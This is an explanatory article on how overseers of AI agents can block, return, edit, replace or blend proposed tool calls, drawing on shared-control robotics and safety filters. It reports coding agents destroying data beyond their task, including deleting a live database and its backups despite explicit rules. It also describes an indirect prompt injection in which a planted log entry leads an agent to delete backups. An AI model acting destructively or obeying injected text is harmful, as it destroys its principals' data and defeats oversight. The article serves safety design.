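# When a safety overseer should modify an AI agent's actions instead of blocking them

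## The choices open to an overseer

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by using other software, for example to run commands, edit files, query databases or send email. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a set of tools it can call. An overseer is a person or program that checks an agent's action before it takes effect and can change or block it. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the principal's intent is what matters.

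An overseer can intervene before an agent acts because a language model only produces text. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a certain command with certain arguments. The overseer checks this request before the surrounding software executes it. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, the overseer receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, then labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, lists what such a check can cover when a tool could do serious damage: whether the agent is authorised to use the tool, whether the user wanted the action, whether the arguments are well formed, whether sensitive values come from a trusted source, and whether the action breaks a policy.

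### Six outcomes and one full disk

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space, and an administrator tells an agent to free some. The agent finds a large folder named "archive" and proposes to delete it. The folder holds several years of old logs that nobody needs, but it also holds the only backups of the customer database. The deletion is the proposed action. The executed action is whatever happens on the server after the overseer decides, and there are six possibilities.

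| Outcome | What happens to the proposed action | On the full disk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It runs unchanged. | The space comes free and the backups are gone. |
| Blend | A weighted mixture of it and the overseer's own choice runs. | No sensible mixture exists. |
| Edit | A changed version runs, usually the closest one that the overseer judges safe. | The logs go and the backups stay. |
| Replace | Another action runs, which the overseer chose without regard to the proposal. | The overseer empties the temporary-files folder and leaves the archive alone. |
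| Return for revision | Nothing runs. The agent learns why and proposes again. | The agent learns about the backups and proposes to delete only the logs. |
| Block | Nothing runs and nothing takes its place. | The backups survive and the disk stays full. |

Blending requires actions that are numbers, such as a speed or a steering angle, so that a weighted average of the agent's and the overseer's commands is also a usable command. It fails here because the agent wants to delete the folder and the overseer would rather compress it, and those two actions cannot be averaged. Deleting a random sixty per cent of the files instead would probably destroy some of the backups.

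Edit and replace are easier to confuse. An edit starts from the proposal, so a different proposal would have led to a different edit. A replacement would have been the same whatever the agent had asked for. (Safety filters, which robotics engineers use to keep a machine out of states it cannot safely leave, come in both kinds.)

Returning an action and blocking it leave the disk in the same condition for the moment, but they differ in what the agent knows afterwards. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an overseer that checks every tool call against a formally written policy, and compares denials with and without feedback. Feedback reduced how often agents repeated a blocked call and raised task success for four of the five models. A return can also turn into a block. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent may retry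 up to a set limit, after which the overseer blocks the call for good and alerts a human, who receives the whole history.

Existing software offers various subsets of the six choices, though none of the four examples here includes a blend. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a human reviewer approve a call, edit its arguments or reject it with feedback, according to its manual, *Human-in-the-Loop*. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules about agents, provides for stopping the agent, asking the user, running a predefined action (a replacement) or having the model re-examine its plan (a return). *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an overseer trained to answer with "proceed", "update" or "refuse". The crudest example, a short script in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, denies any command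 that contains "rm -rf", the Unix instruction to delete a folder and everything in it without asking. The script would save the backups, but it would also stop the agent from deleting a folder that contains only logs.

Agents have made mistakes very like the one in the example. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* describes a coding agent that was asked to clear a project's cache and reportedly wiped the developer's whole drive. On April 24, 2026, another coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting some cloud storage,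 which turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took one call to the cloud provider, Railway, whose system required no confirmation. Railway later said that it had restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

### Shared control

Engineers faced most of these choices long before language models could run commands, in machines that a person steers with a computer's help. In shared control, as they call it, the person and the computer both determine the machine's movements. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) define the term more narrowly in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*. The person and the computer must act at the same time, in one loop of sensing and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal conditions. This definition excludes traded control, in which the two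 take turns, as a pilot and an autopilot do. By this definition, an overseer that blends its actions with the agent's is sharing control, while one that takes over temporarily and then hands control back is trading it.

Modifying actions can be useful when a person controls a robot arm. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa had people use their own movements to steer a robot's arm and pick up objects from a table. The person knows things that the robot's model lacks, such as that the arm should take more care near a glass of water than near a box of tissues. But guiding a robot through every motion is slow and tiring, so the robot works out which object the person is reaching for and helps the arm get there. Its designers can set the amount of help anywhere from almost none to full autonomy.

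*CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a wheelchair in which the person corrects the machine, instead of the reverse. The user picks a destination and the chair drives there, but the user can push the joystick at any time to change the path. Twenty-one people without impairments rode it along a corridor of about 25 metres, past whiteboards and two inflatable dummies, twice in each of three modes. The chair hit obstacles 158 times when driving itself, 27 times under manual control and 18 times under shared control. The difference between 27 and 18 is not statistically significant, and everyone tried the shared mode last, after the most practice, so the study does not show that shared control is safer than manual driving. It does show far fewer collisions when a person occasionally corrected a poor autopilot than when the autopilot drove alone. Shared control also took much less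 effort than manual driving, with joystick use falling from 61% to 14%.

A car can share control with its driver through force. Abbink and colleagues describe a gas pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot according to the distance to the car in front. The pedal uses the same sensors as adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance by itself, but the driver feels the correction and can override it by pressing harder. In heavy traffic on the expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul, drivers preferred this pedal to cruise control, mainly because they had to keep switching cruise control off and on.

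Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, divide shared control into three parts: estimating intent, planning, and combining the plan with the user's command. The estimate comes first because the input is often poor. A person with a severe disability may steer with a chin joystick or a neural implant, which give few and noisy signals to a machine that can move in many ways. Song and colleagues treat the problem as one of Bayesian inference:

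*p*(*i* | *u*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*u* | *i*) · *p*(*i* | *c*)

Here *i* is the intent, *u* the user's command and *c* the context. The last term is the probability of the intent before the command arrives, and the term before it is the probability of the command if the user had that intent. Suppose the movement so far makes it 70% likely that the user wants a bottle and 30% likely that they want a box. The joystick then tilts towards the box. If such a tilt happens 80% of the time when a user wants the box, and 20% of the time, through tremor, when they want the bottle, the probability of the box rises to about 63%. The box is now the more likely target, but far from certain.

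Planning then produces an obstacle-free path to the likely goal. The last part is arbitration, the rule that sets how much each party's input counts in the executed action. It may be a fixed weight, a weight that grows with the machine's confidence, or a switch. The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* notes that too little autonomy keeps the user's workload high, while too much reduces the user's sense of being in control. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that no single setting suits every case, because the right one depends on the machine's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

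All three parts have counterparts in overseeing an AI agent. In the full-disk case, the overseer needs an estimate of what the administrator wants (an intent model), some idea of a better action, and a rule for deciding whether to run that action or the agent's.

### Whose intent the proposal carries

The parallel is weaker in where the input comes from. With the arm, the wheelchair and the car, the person at the controls is also the principal, the one whose intent counts. Their input may be shaky, but because it comes from them, a machine that stays close to it will usually stay close to their intent as well.

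An agent interprets the administrator's instruction and reads whatever files and web pages it comes across before it proposes an action, and it may get the task wrong. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent ran the deletion even though the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules.

The proposal may also reflect someone else's intent. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them against the principal's wishes. Sun and colleagues distinguish two forms. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the instructions in something a tool returns, such as a web page or a file. In direct injection, the attacker adds them to the user's own request. This is hard to do in practice, and researchers use it mainly as a stress test. In the full-disk example, an outsider could submit a web form that gets recorded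 in a log file, claiming that the archive folder is obsolete and that any clean-up should remove it. The agent reads the log while looking for things to delete, then proposes deleting the archive, and the proposal looks exactly like an honest one.

Altering a command as little as possible respects the user when the command comes from a wheelchair user, but when an attacker has injected the command, it preserves as much of the attacker's plan as possible. An overseer of agents therefore needs evidence of intent from outside the proposed action, and the best source is usually the original instruction. Song and colleagues note that asking users of assistive devices to state their goal is inefficient and sometimes impossible, whereas an agent's principal has normally written the goal down. However, the written instruction often lacks detail. "Free some disk space", for example, doesn't mention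 backups, so the overseer has to infer what the principal would want done with them.

### Small movements and single commands

A robot's controller issues motor commands many times a second, and each moves the robot a little. If the controller nudges a wheelchair the wrong way, the user sees it and pushes back, and the next commands can undo most of the error. Abbink and colleagues make it a design rule that when person and machine conflict, the machine should leave the person the time and ability to influence what it does.

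Software commands are discrete, and a single command can do all the damage. Nobody at PocketOS could have counteracted the deletion while it was happening. Some effects can't be reversed. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, which can't be undone once that person has read it. Deleting a file from a local disk without a backup is equally final, which is why the second half of the archive folder matters much more than the first.

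An overseer can usually pause a software agent while it decides what to do, which a driving aid cannot do with a car in moving traffic. LangChain's toolkit, for example, saves the agent's state, waits for a reviewer's decision, and resumes from the same point. The overseer can therefore spend minutes on a decision that a driving aid must make in a fraction of a second. It often needs that time because it may get only one chance.

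### How to judge an intervention

Four things matter when comparing the six outcomes. The most obvious is safety, which means avoiding collisions in the wheelchair study and forbidden calls in software. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents without an overseer executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and agents with one executed none.

An overseer that blocks every action is perfectly safe, but it also stops the agent from completing any task, so task success has to be measured separately from safety. Sun and colleagues tested existing overseers on tasks that contained injected instructions. Even when these overseers detected the risk, the agent completed the user's legitimate task in less than 2.31% of cases.

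Predictability is whether the people involved, and the agent, can tell what the overseer will do. In an experiment reported in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020), people steering a robot arm found the system more predictable and were more willing to hand over control when they could see the assistant's intended path and goal in augmented reality. For agents, LangChain warns that a large edit may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool again, or do something unexpected.

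It should also remain clear afterwards who is responsible for what happened. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. He also pointed to earlier complaints about Cursor and to Railway's lack of a confirmation step, and he contacted lawyers. No overseer had altered the command in that case. If an overseer edits the administrator's clean-up so that it deletes only the logs, and an auditor asks for those logs a year later, the overseer is one more party that contributed to the deletion.

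## Blending the agent's action with the overseer's

The standard rule for blending in shared control is linear:

executed = (1 − α) × operator input + α × machine policy

The operator input is the command the person gives. The machine policy supplies the command the computer would give if it were steering alone. The arbitration weight, α, sets how much control the computer has, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). With α at 0.25, if a wheelchair user steers 10 degrees left and the computer would steer 30 degrees left, the chair turns 15 degrees left.

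Dragan and Srinivasa's *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* described robot assistance in general as policy blending and showed how earlier systems fit that description. Trautman's *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) called the linear rule a de facto standard and cited eight wheelchair papers that used it.

The same arithmetic applies when the person oversees the machine. In *SAPS* (2026), a robot arm runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A person watches and can add commands. The model's command is the proposed action and the person is the overseer, so this case is closer to the oversight of an AI agent than the wheelchair is. *SAPS* covers three kinds of arbitration. In takeover, the person's command replaces the model's as soon as the person gives one. In equal blending, each command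 gets half the weight while the person is steering, and the model regains full control when the person stops. The third kind continuously adjusts α according to how closely the two commands agree.

### How much weight the machine gets

A fixed weight gives the machine the same share of control however reliable its prediction of the user's goal is. A robot that has correctly identified which cup the user wants could do nearly all the reaching, while one that is guessing should do very little. Designers therefore often have the system recompute α at every step, usually from the machine's confidence in the predicted goal, its distance from that goal, or the disagreement between the two commands.

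Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, combined all of these. Their robot arm has a camera on its wrist and treats every object it detects on the table as a possible goal. For each object, the robot works out the next step towards it and a confidence score:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

Agreement is +1 when a full push on the joystick points the same way as the robot's step, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposed. If the robot's hand is 10 centimetres from a cup, the distance term is about 0.63, with distances measured in metres. The confidence is then 0.93 if the user steers straight at the cup and 0.33 if the user steers straight away from it. The robot picks the object with the highest confidence, and α rises with that confidence up to a maximum of 0.8.

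Belsare and colleagues chose the cap because earlier research had found that people like to keep control and be able to correct the robot. A user who wants the robot to carry on alone can let go of the joystick.

Eighteen people tried the system on three tabletop tasks. They also did each task with the joystick alone, and with an assistant that used the same formulas but got its object positions from a list instead of a camera. In the simplest task, where the list was correct, both assistants cut joystick input significantly. In another, the researchers left the real target off the list and placed it behind two listed objects. The list-based assistant kept steering towards one or the other of these, and one participant complained that the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". Average frustration with this assistant was 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 for the joystick alone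 and 2.1 for the camera-based assistant. Nobody chose the list-based assistant as their favourite for that task. Belsare and colleagues say the cap made it possible for users to overcome the robot's steering.

Even with the cap, the robot's command can outweigh the person's. If the person and the robot push in exactly opposite directions with equal force and α is 0.8, the arm still moves the robot's way, at 60% of full speed. But a determined person can lower α, because resisting the robot reduces the agreement term and dragging the hand away from the wrong object reduces the distance term.

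Confidence about the goal is also not enough if the robot is bad at the task. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) therefore multiplies the robot's confidence about what the person wants by its confidence that it can do it:

α = σ(κ × (intent confidence × capability confidence − τ) − disagreement)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant τ sets how much confidence the robot needs before it gets half the control, κ sets how sharply control shifts around that point, and disagreement runs from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). With illustrative values of κ = 10 and τ = 0.5, a robot with an intent confidence of 0.9 and a capability confidence of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.90 if the person is steering the same way and 0.77 if the person is steering the opposite way. If its capability confidence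 drops to 0.4, its weight falls to 0.20 even when the two agree completely. With these settings, the person's resistance affects the weight much less than the robot's capability confidence does.

*BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for teaching robots through human corrections, gives the person more control when their command points away from the robot's, when the robot's policy is uncertain, and when they push the joystick hard. Counting force makes sense because a hard push is less likely to be an accident than a slight one.

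Disagreement between the person and the machine is still hard to interpret. Song and colleagues point out that when a command suddenly departs from the machine's prediction, the person may have changed their mind or the input device may have produced noise. Some systems hand control back to the person once disagreement passes a threshold, but designers have no theory for choosing that threshold, and a command that passes it may still be noise.

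### Helping before the goal is clear

A machine that must identify the goal before it helps may be of little use for much of the task. Shervin Javdani and colleagues developed an alternative that considers all the possible goals at once. At each step, the machine takes the action *a* that minimises the expected cost:

Σ *p*(*g*) × *C*(*a*, *g*)

The sum runs over every goal *g* the person might have. The first factor, *p*(*g*), is the probability of that goal given the person's input so far. The second is the total cost, for example in time, of taking action *a* now and then reaching *g* in the best possible way.

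Suppose a bottle and a box stand 10 centimetres apart on a table, 60 centimetres ahead of the robot's hand, and the user is equally likely to want either. An assistant that waits until it is 80% sure does nothing. But moving the hand 10 centimetres straight ahead brings it almost 10 centimetres closer to both objects, so the move helps whichever one the user wants. The robot can cover most of the distance before it needs to know which one that is.

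The formula is a simplification, because an exact solution would have to account for everything the machine might learn from the person's later commands, which is too much to compute. The method instead assumes that the machine will learn the true goal immediately after the current step, which is why it is called hindsight optimisation. As a result, the machine never acts just to find out what the person wants, since the method assumes it will get that information anyway.

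Javdani and colleagues tested the method on people steering a robot arm. In the first study, ten people grasped objects using hindsight optimisation and a blending method that predicted the goal before it helped. Hindsight optimisation was faster and needed less user input, but participants did not prefer it. Their opinions were mixed, and they described a trade-off between finishing quickly and staying in control. The second study, a feeding task with 23 people, compared four methods, including direct control, blending and full autonomy, on speed, input, success and felt control. Overall, hindsight optimisation reached goals faster and with less input than methods that predict the goal before acting.

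A later test by Song and colleagues was much less favourable. Twenty-six beginners used the arrow keys to drive a virtual robot around obstacles to a target, with 20 trials for each of three methods. The methods were direct control, hindsight optimisation combined with an artificial potential field (which steers a robot as if obstacles pushed it away), and the researchers' own system.

| Method | Reached the target | Collided | Ran out of commands | Preferred by |
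|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% | 6 people |
| Hindsight optimisation with potential field | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% | 1 person |
| Song and colleagues' system | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% | 19 people |

Participants called the hindsight method "too aggressive" and had trouble anticipating what it would do. They rated it less safe than direct control, even though the two had nearly the same collision rate.

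This doesn't refute the earlier result. The potential field caused some of the trouble by making the robot bounce back and forth in narrow passages, and hindsight optimisation doesn't need a potential field. Driving with arrow keys is also easy enough that unassisted beginners reached the target about 95% of the time, which left little room for help. But the intent model caused some of the trouble too. When other possible targets stood close to the real one, the assistant sometimes dragged the robot towards them, and when the robot had to pass through a wrong target on the way, the assistant could try to keep it there. If an assistant guesses the wrong target, starting to help early means it interferes with the user sooner.

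*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a system that checks whether uncertainty about the goal affects the robot's next move. The robot has a separate policy for each possible goal, and each policy recommends a direction. The system combines these recommendations into a single probability distribution over directions. If the distribution has one peak, either the policies agree or one of them is far more likely than the rest, and the robot should lead. If it has several peaks, the robot has reached a decision point, and the person should lead.

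With the bottle and the box, this approach also lets the robot move forward while both policies recommend it, then gives the person control near the end, when the recommended directions separate. The person also gets control at an obstacle if the policies for the two objects recommend passing it on different sides. Oh and colleagues trained the system by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. They penalised it at decision points for departing from the person's command, and elsewhere for departing from the robot's policy for the true goal. It outperformed direct control in simulation, but the users were simulated too, so the experiment can't show whether real users would like the changes of control.

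### Two safe paths and one crash

Obstacles also cause problems for the linear rule itself. Trautman argued that the rule is a special case of a more general model, and that the conditions it needs to work often don't hold.

The general model starts from two uncertain quantities: the path *h* that the operator intends and the path *r* that the robot should take. It assigns a probability to each pair of paths:

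*p*(*h*, *r*) ∝ agreement(*h*, *r*) × *p*(*h* | operator input) × *p*(*r* | surroundings)

The middle factor is larger for paths that fit what the operator has done, and the last is larger for paths that are safe and efficient. The agreement factor, exp(−(*h* − *r*)² / 2γ), is largest when the two paths coincide. The constant γ sets how far the robot may depart from the operator. The system finds the most probable pair of paths and executes the robot's path.

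Two simplifications turn this model into the linear rule. First, take the operator's input *u* literally, so that there is no uncertainty about *h*. Second, assume that the planner has a single best path *m*, with the probability of other paths falling off around it in a bell curve of variance *s*². What remains is the product of two bell curves, one centred on *u* with variance γ and one centred on *m* with variance *s*². The product peaks at

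*r* = (*s*² × *u* + γ × *m*) / (*s*² + γ)

This is the linear rule with α = γ / (γ + *s*²). The machine gets more weight when its planner is precise (a small *s*²) or when the designer lets it depart further from the operator (a large γ). So the weighted average is justified as long as there is only one good way to go.

An obstacle usually creates two. Suppose one lies straight ahead and covers everything from 1 metre left of centre to 1 metre right of it, or from −1 to +1. The operator aims to pass on the left at −1.5 metres, and the machine aims to pass on the right at +1.5 metres. Treat the robot as a point, to keep the sums simple. Either path is safe by half a metre. The linear rule sends the robot to

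(1 − α) × (−1.5) + α × 1.5 = −1.5 + 3α

| α | Where the robot passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 m | Clear on the left |
| 1/6 | −1.0 m | Touches the left edge |
| 0.5 | 0 m | Hits the middle |
| 0.8 | +0.9 m | Hits the right side |
| 5/6 | +1.0 m | Touches the right edge |
| 1 | +1.5 m | Clear on the right |

Every α between 1/6 and 5/6 causes a collision. That range includes the equal blend and the cap of 0.8 that Belsare and colleagues chose so that the person would always keep some control. Under that cap, a fully confident machine leaves the operator a fifth of the control and crashes in this situation. It would avoid the collision if it had full control.

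Even a carefully chosen α gives an unsatisfying result. If α is close to 1, the machine overrides an operator whose path was safe, and if it is close to 0, the operator gets no help.

The general model doesn't have this problem because it can represent both paths. Suppose the planner gives the right-hand path a probability of 60% and the left-hand path 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and γ is 1 square metre. The right-hand path is 3 metres from where the operator is aiming, so the agreement factor divides its probability by about 86, while the left-hand path's probability isn't reduced. The left-hand path ends up about 57 times as probable as the right-hand one, and the robot goes left with the operator, even though the planner alone would have gone right.

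The model also works when the operator is heading for the obstacle. If the operator aims at +0.2 metres, the same calculation selects the gap on the right. The linear rule would also reach that gap, but only with an α above about 0.62, so the system would need extra logic to detect the mistake and raise α.

Trautman proved more generally that if either the operator's intentions or the planner's options have more than one peak, linear blending is not in general the best combination of agreement, safety and efficiency, however agreement is defined. The exception is when the operator's most likely path and the planner's best path are close together, because averaging them then does no harm.

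Another objection is that some systems use the operator's input twice. They use it to predict a goal and plan a path there, then average that path with the same input. A stray movement of the joystick can therefore pull the robot off course through both the plan and the average. The designer could try to compensate by adjusting α, but Trautman saw no statistically sound way to do it.

### How much the problem matters in practice

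Trautman's paper contains no experiments, and the obstacle example leaves out how the operator and the machine react as the robot moves. A real operator who sees the robot drifting towards the obstacle will steer harder, and the machine recalculates its path many times a second. Often one of them will give way to the other before the robot reaches the obstacle.

In *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues compared the two approaches in a wheelchair simulator. Participants drove a virtual wheelchair down a corridor with several tight spots and through a narrow doorway, using a joystick, a head array (switches operated with the head) and a sip-and-puff switch (operated by breath). With each device, they drove once without help, once with linear blending and once with a practical version of Trautman's model. Thirteen able-bodied people took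 part, but the analysis covers ten because three could not complete the course with the sip-and-puff switch.

| Average collisions | No help | Linear blending | Trautman's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head array | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |

When people drove with the head array or the sip-and-puff switch, both kinds of help significantly reduced collisions. Neither made a significant difference with the joystick. Linear blending did slightly better with the head array and Trautman's model did better with the sip-and-puff switch, but the test included only ten people and their results varied widely, so it doesn't clearly show which method is better. *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) reports that the probabilistic approach was safer, particularly for novices.

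Linear blending probably did so well because of how Ezeh and colleagues set α. They used α = e^(−*C* × clearance), where clearance measures the free space along the planned path and the constant *C* gives the planner very strong control near obstacles. As the wheelchair approaches a wall, α approaches 1 and the planner takes over, so the system spends little time in the middle range where averaging is dangerous. The drawback is that the planner chooses which way to go just when the person may have a preference.

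Another remedy is to blend first and check afterwards. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) lowers α as the person's and the robot's commanded positions move apart. It then passes the blended target to a separate step that looks for safe joint positions for the robot. Such a step can stop the arm from hitting something, but it receives only the blended target. If that target lies in the middle of the obstacle, the step has no information that the operator wanted to go left.

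Song and colleagues' system keeps several possible paths, as Trautman recommended, and uses the person's command to judge which of them the person is following. They criticise many earlier versions of Trautman's model for losing much of the advantage of this approach by describing the user's intent as a single bell curve around the current input. Their system had no collisions in the test with 26 people, but it sometimes overrode the user so persistently that the robot never reached the target. In some of these failures, the system kept preventing the person from going around an obstacle the way they wanted. The researchers had trained it on paths from a planning program because they could not collect enough from the participants, and those paths left out some routes that people wanted to take, so keeping several options open did not help with those routes.

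### From steering to software

When an agent's action is a number, an overseer can average it with its own choice. If a purchasing agent proposes to order 100 boxes of paper and the overseer would order 20, the average of 60 is at least a sensible order. But in software too, the values between two acceptable actions can be unacceptable. Suppose an agent proposes to restart a company's server at 02:00, the overseer would do it at 22:00 the same day, and the staff need the server from 08:00 to 18:00. Either time would be fine, but an equal blend would restart the server at noon, when the staff need it.

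The rules for setting α also need rethinking. Several of the robots give the operator more control when the operator disagrees with the machine, on the assumption that operators know best what they want. An overseer that applied this rule to an AI agent would reduce its own influence whenever the agent proposed something unexpected, including when the proposal came from an instruction planted by an attacker and the overseer had the most reason to intervene.

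Commands such as "delete" and "compress" can't be averaged, but a language model produces numbers just before it produces words. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token. An overseer can change the scores before the draw.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, do this in a guardrail, an overseer that detects dangerous actions and supplies safer ones. They trained a small language model to estimate, for each token, how well the system could still avoid failure after choosing it. When the guardrail writes an action, it combines these safety scores with a base model's ordinary scores:

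*p*(token) ∝ exp((base score + β × safety score) / *T*)

The constant β sets how much safety counts. The temperature, *T*, sets how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the guardrail nearly always picks the token with the highest combined score. During training, the guardrail picks the token with the best safety score. When the guardrail is in use, Pandya and colleagues add the base model's scores so that the text is coherent and varied.

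Adding scores inside the exponential amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a token does well only if both the base model and the safety model give it a reasonable score. Similarly, a path in Trautman's model has to suit both the operator and the planner. Combining the models this way avoids averaging two good tokens into a bad third one.

The problem can return when tokens are combined. In the full-disk example from the previous section, the archive folder holds both old logs and the only backups, and "delete logs" and "compress archive" would both be acceptable commands. Suppose each word is one token and the first token sampled is "delete". That is still safe, because "logs" can follow. For the next token, the base model gives "archive" a score of 2 and "logs" a score of 1, the safety scores are −1 for "archive" and +1 for "logs", and the temperature is 1.

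| β | Chance of "delete archive" | Chance of "delete logs" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 5% | 95% |

The safety scores are all correct and make the disaster much less likely, but even at β = 2, about one command in twenty destroys the backups. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to about one in 400. That rate might be acceptable for a chatbot's choice of words, but deleting the backups even once can be irreversible.

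Always choosing the token with the highest combined score would remove the randomness, but it still would not guarantee a safe action, because the base model's score can outweigh the safety model's. If the base model gave "archive" a score of 6 instead of 2, the combined score at β = 2 would be 4 for "archive" and 3 for "logs", and the overseer would delete the backups every time. A larger β would prevent this, but the overseer would then rely less on the base model, which makes the text coherent.

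The safety scores are learned predictions, so they can also be wrong. In a driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues found that their guardrail overestimated its ability to recover from danger, so some failures remained. Predicting the effect of a command can be harder still, since it depends on more than the command's wording. "Delete logs" may be harmless on one server but erase the backups on another where someone has stored them in the logs folder.

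To mix scores, the overseer also needs them for every candidate token while the text is being written, and a finished tool call no longer contains them. Pandya and colleagues avoid this problem by mixing scores only in the guardrail's own text, so the guardrail can protect an agent without access to its internals. It first judges the agent's proposed action and lets it through if it seems safe. Otherwise, it writes its own action and executes that instead. Mixing token scores is thus a way to compose a replacement, and the finished command still needs a check before it runs.

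## Editing to the nearest safe action

A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it only if it would lead to danger, whereas a blend changes nearly every action, including those that were fine. Engineers use such filters when they cannot fully verify the main controller, which may be a person, a neural network or a complicated program. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the filter does not depend on how the controller arrives at its proposals, so engineers can change the controller without verifying the filter again.

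*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter as a combination of a monitor that judges whether a proposed action keeps the system safe, a fallback policy that can keep it safe by itself, and a rule for intervening. An engineer has to define failure before building any of these.

### From failures to safe states

The failure set contains every state that the machine must never enter. For a vehicle driving towards a wall, these are the positions beyond the wall's surface. A monitor that only checked whether the vehicle was in the failure set would react too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

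The safe set therefore excludes such states. It contains only the states from which some course of action avoids failure for good. To find it, engineers compute a safety value function:

*V*(state) = the largest, over all courses of action, of the smallest future margin

The margin measures how far the machine is from failure. Here it is the distance to the wall, which is negative beyond the wall. So *V* is the smallest that distance will ever get if the vehicle takes the best available actions to avoid the wall. If *V* is zero or more, the state is in the safe set.

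For a car heading straight for a wall, the best course is to brake as hard as possible. A car at distance *d* and speed *v*, whose brakes can take off *b* metres per second every second, needs *v*² / 2*b* metres to stop, so

*V* = *d* − *v*² / 2*b*

With *b* = 6, a car that is 4 metres away and moving at 6 metres per second has a value of 1, because it can stop a metre short of the wall. At 2 metres and the same speed, the value is −1 and a crash is certain.

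Most machines have no such simple formula, and a computer has to work *V* out step by step:

*V*(state) = the smaller of (the margin now) and (the best *V* reachable in one step)

The computer can divide the possible states into a grid and repeat this calculation until the numbers stop changing. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the machine. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six variables. For a filter in a car-racing simulator, the team trained neural networks to approximate the value function, which took more than three weeks on one computer.

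Once *V* is available, the monitor can predict the state a proposed action would produce and look up that state's value. The fallback policy can pick the action that leads to the highest value.

### Two rules for intervening

Last-resort switching leaves the proposal alone for as long as possible:

executed = the proposed action if *V*(next state) ≥ 0, and the fallback action otherwise

The fallback action does not depend on the proposal, so in the terms used earlier this is a replacement.

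Minimal modification is an edit. It looks for the action *u* that is closest to the proposed action *u*ₚ and meets a safety condition:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to *h*(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) × *h*(current state)

The function *h* is a control barrier function. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and every safe state must have at least one available action that meets the condition. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of its current value that *h* may lose in one step. Since the safety value function can serve as *h*, both rules can run on the same monitor.

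*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this approach for use in cars. A quadratic program minimises a squared quantity, here the change to the proposal, under linear constraints. For many machines, a computer can solve one at every control step. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents the method as a way to make an existing controller safe with the smallest possible change. In the simplest case, with one barrier and no limits on the controls, the solution is a short formula. The filter changes the proposal in the direction that raises *h* fastest, and only as far as the condition requires.

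Suppose a vehicle is 4 metres from a wall and its controller keeps proposing a speed of 6 metres per second. The filter runs once every half second, and λ is 0.5, so the vehicle may cover at most half the remaining distance per step. Assume for simplicity that the vehicle can change speed instantly. Then it can always stop, so every position in front of the wall is safe, and *h* is the distance to the wall.

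At 6 metres per second, the vehicle would cover 3 metres in the first half second. The barrier condition allows only 2 metres, so the nearest permitted speed is 4 metres per second. Half a second later, the vehicle is 2 metres from the wall and may cover only 1 metre, so the limit drops to 2 metres per second. Last-resort switching allows the full 6 metres per second for the first half second, because the vehicle would end up 1 metre short of the wall. The same speed in the next half second would take it through the wall, so the filter has to stop the vehicle outright.

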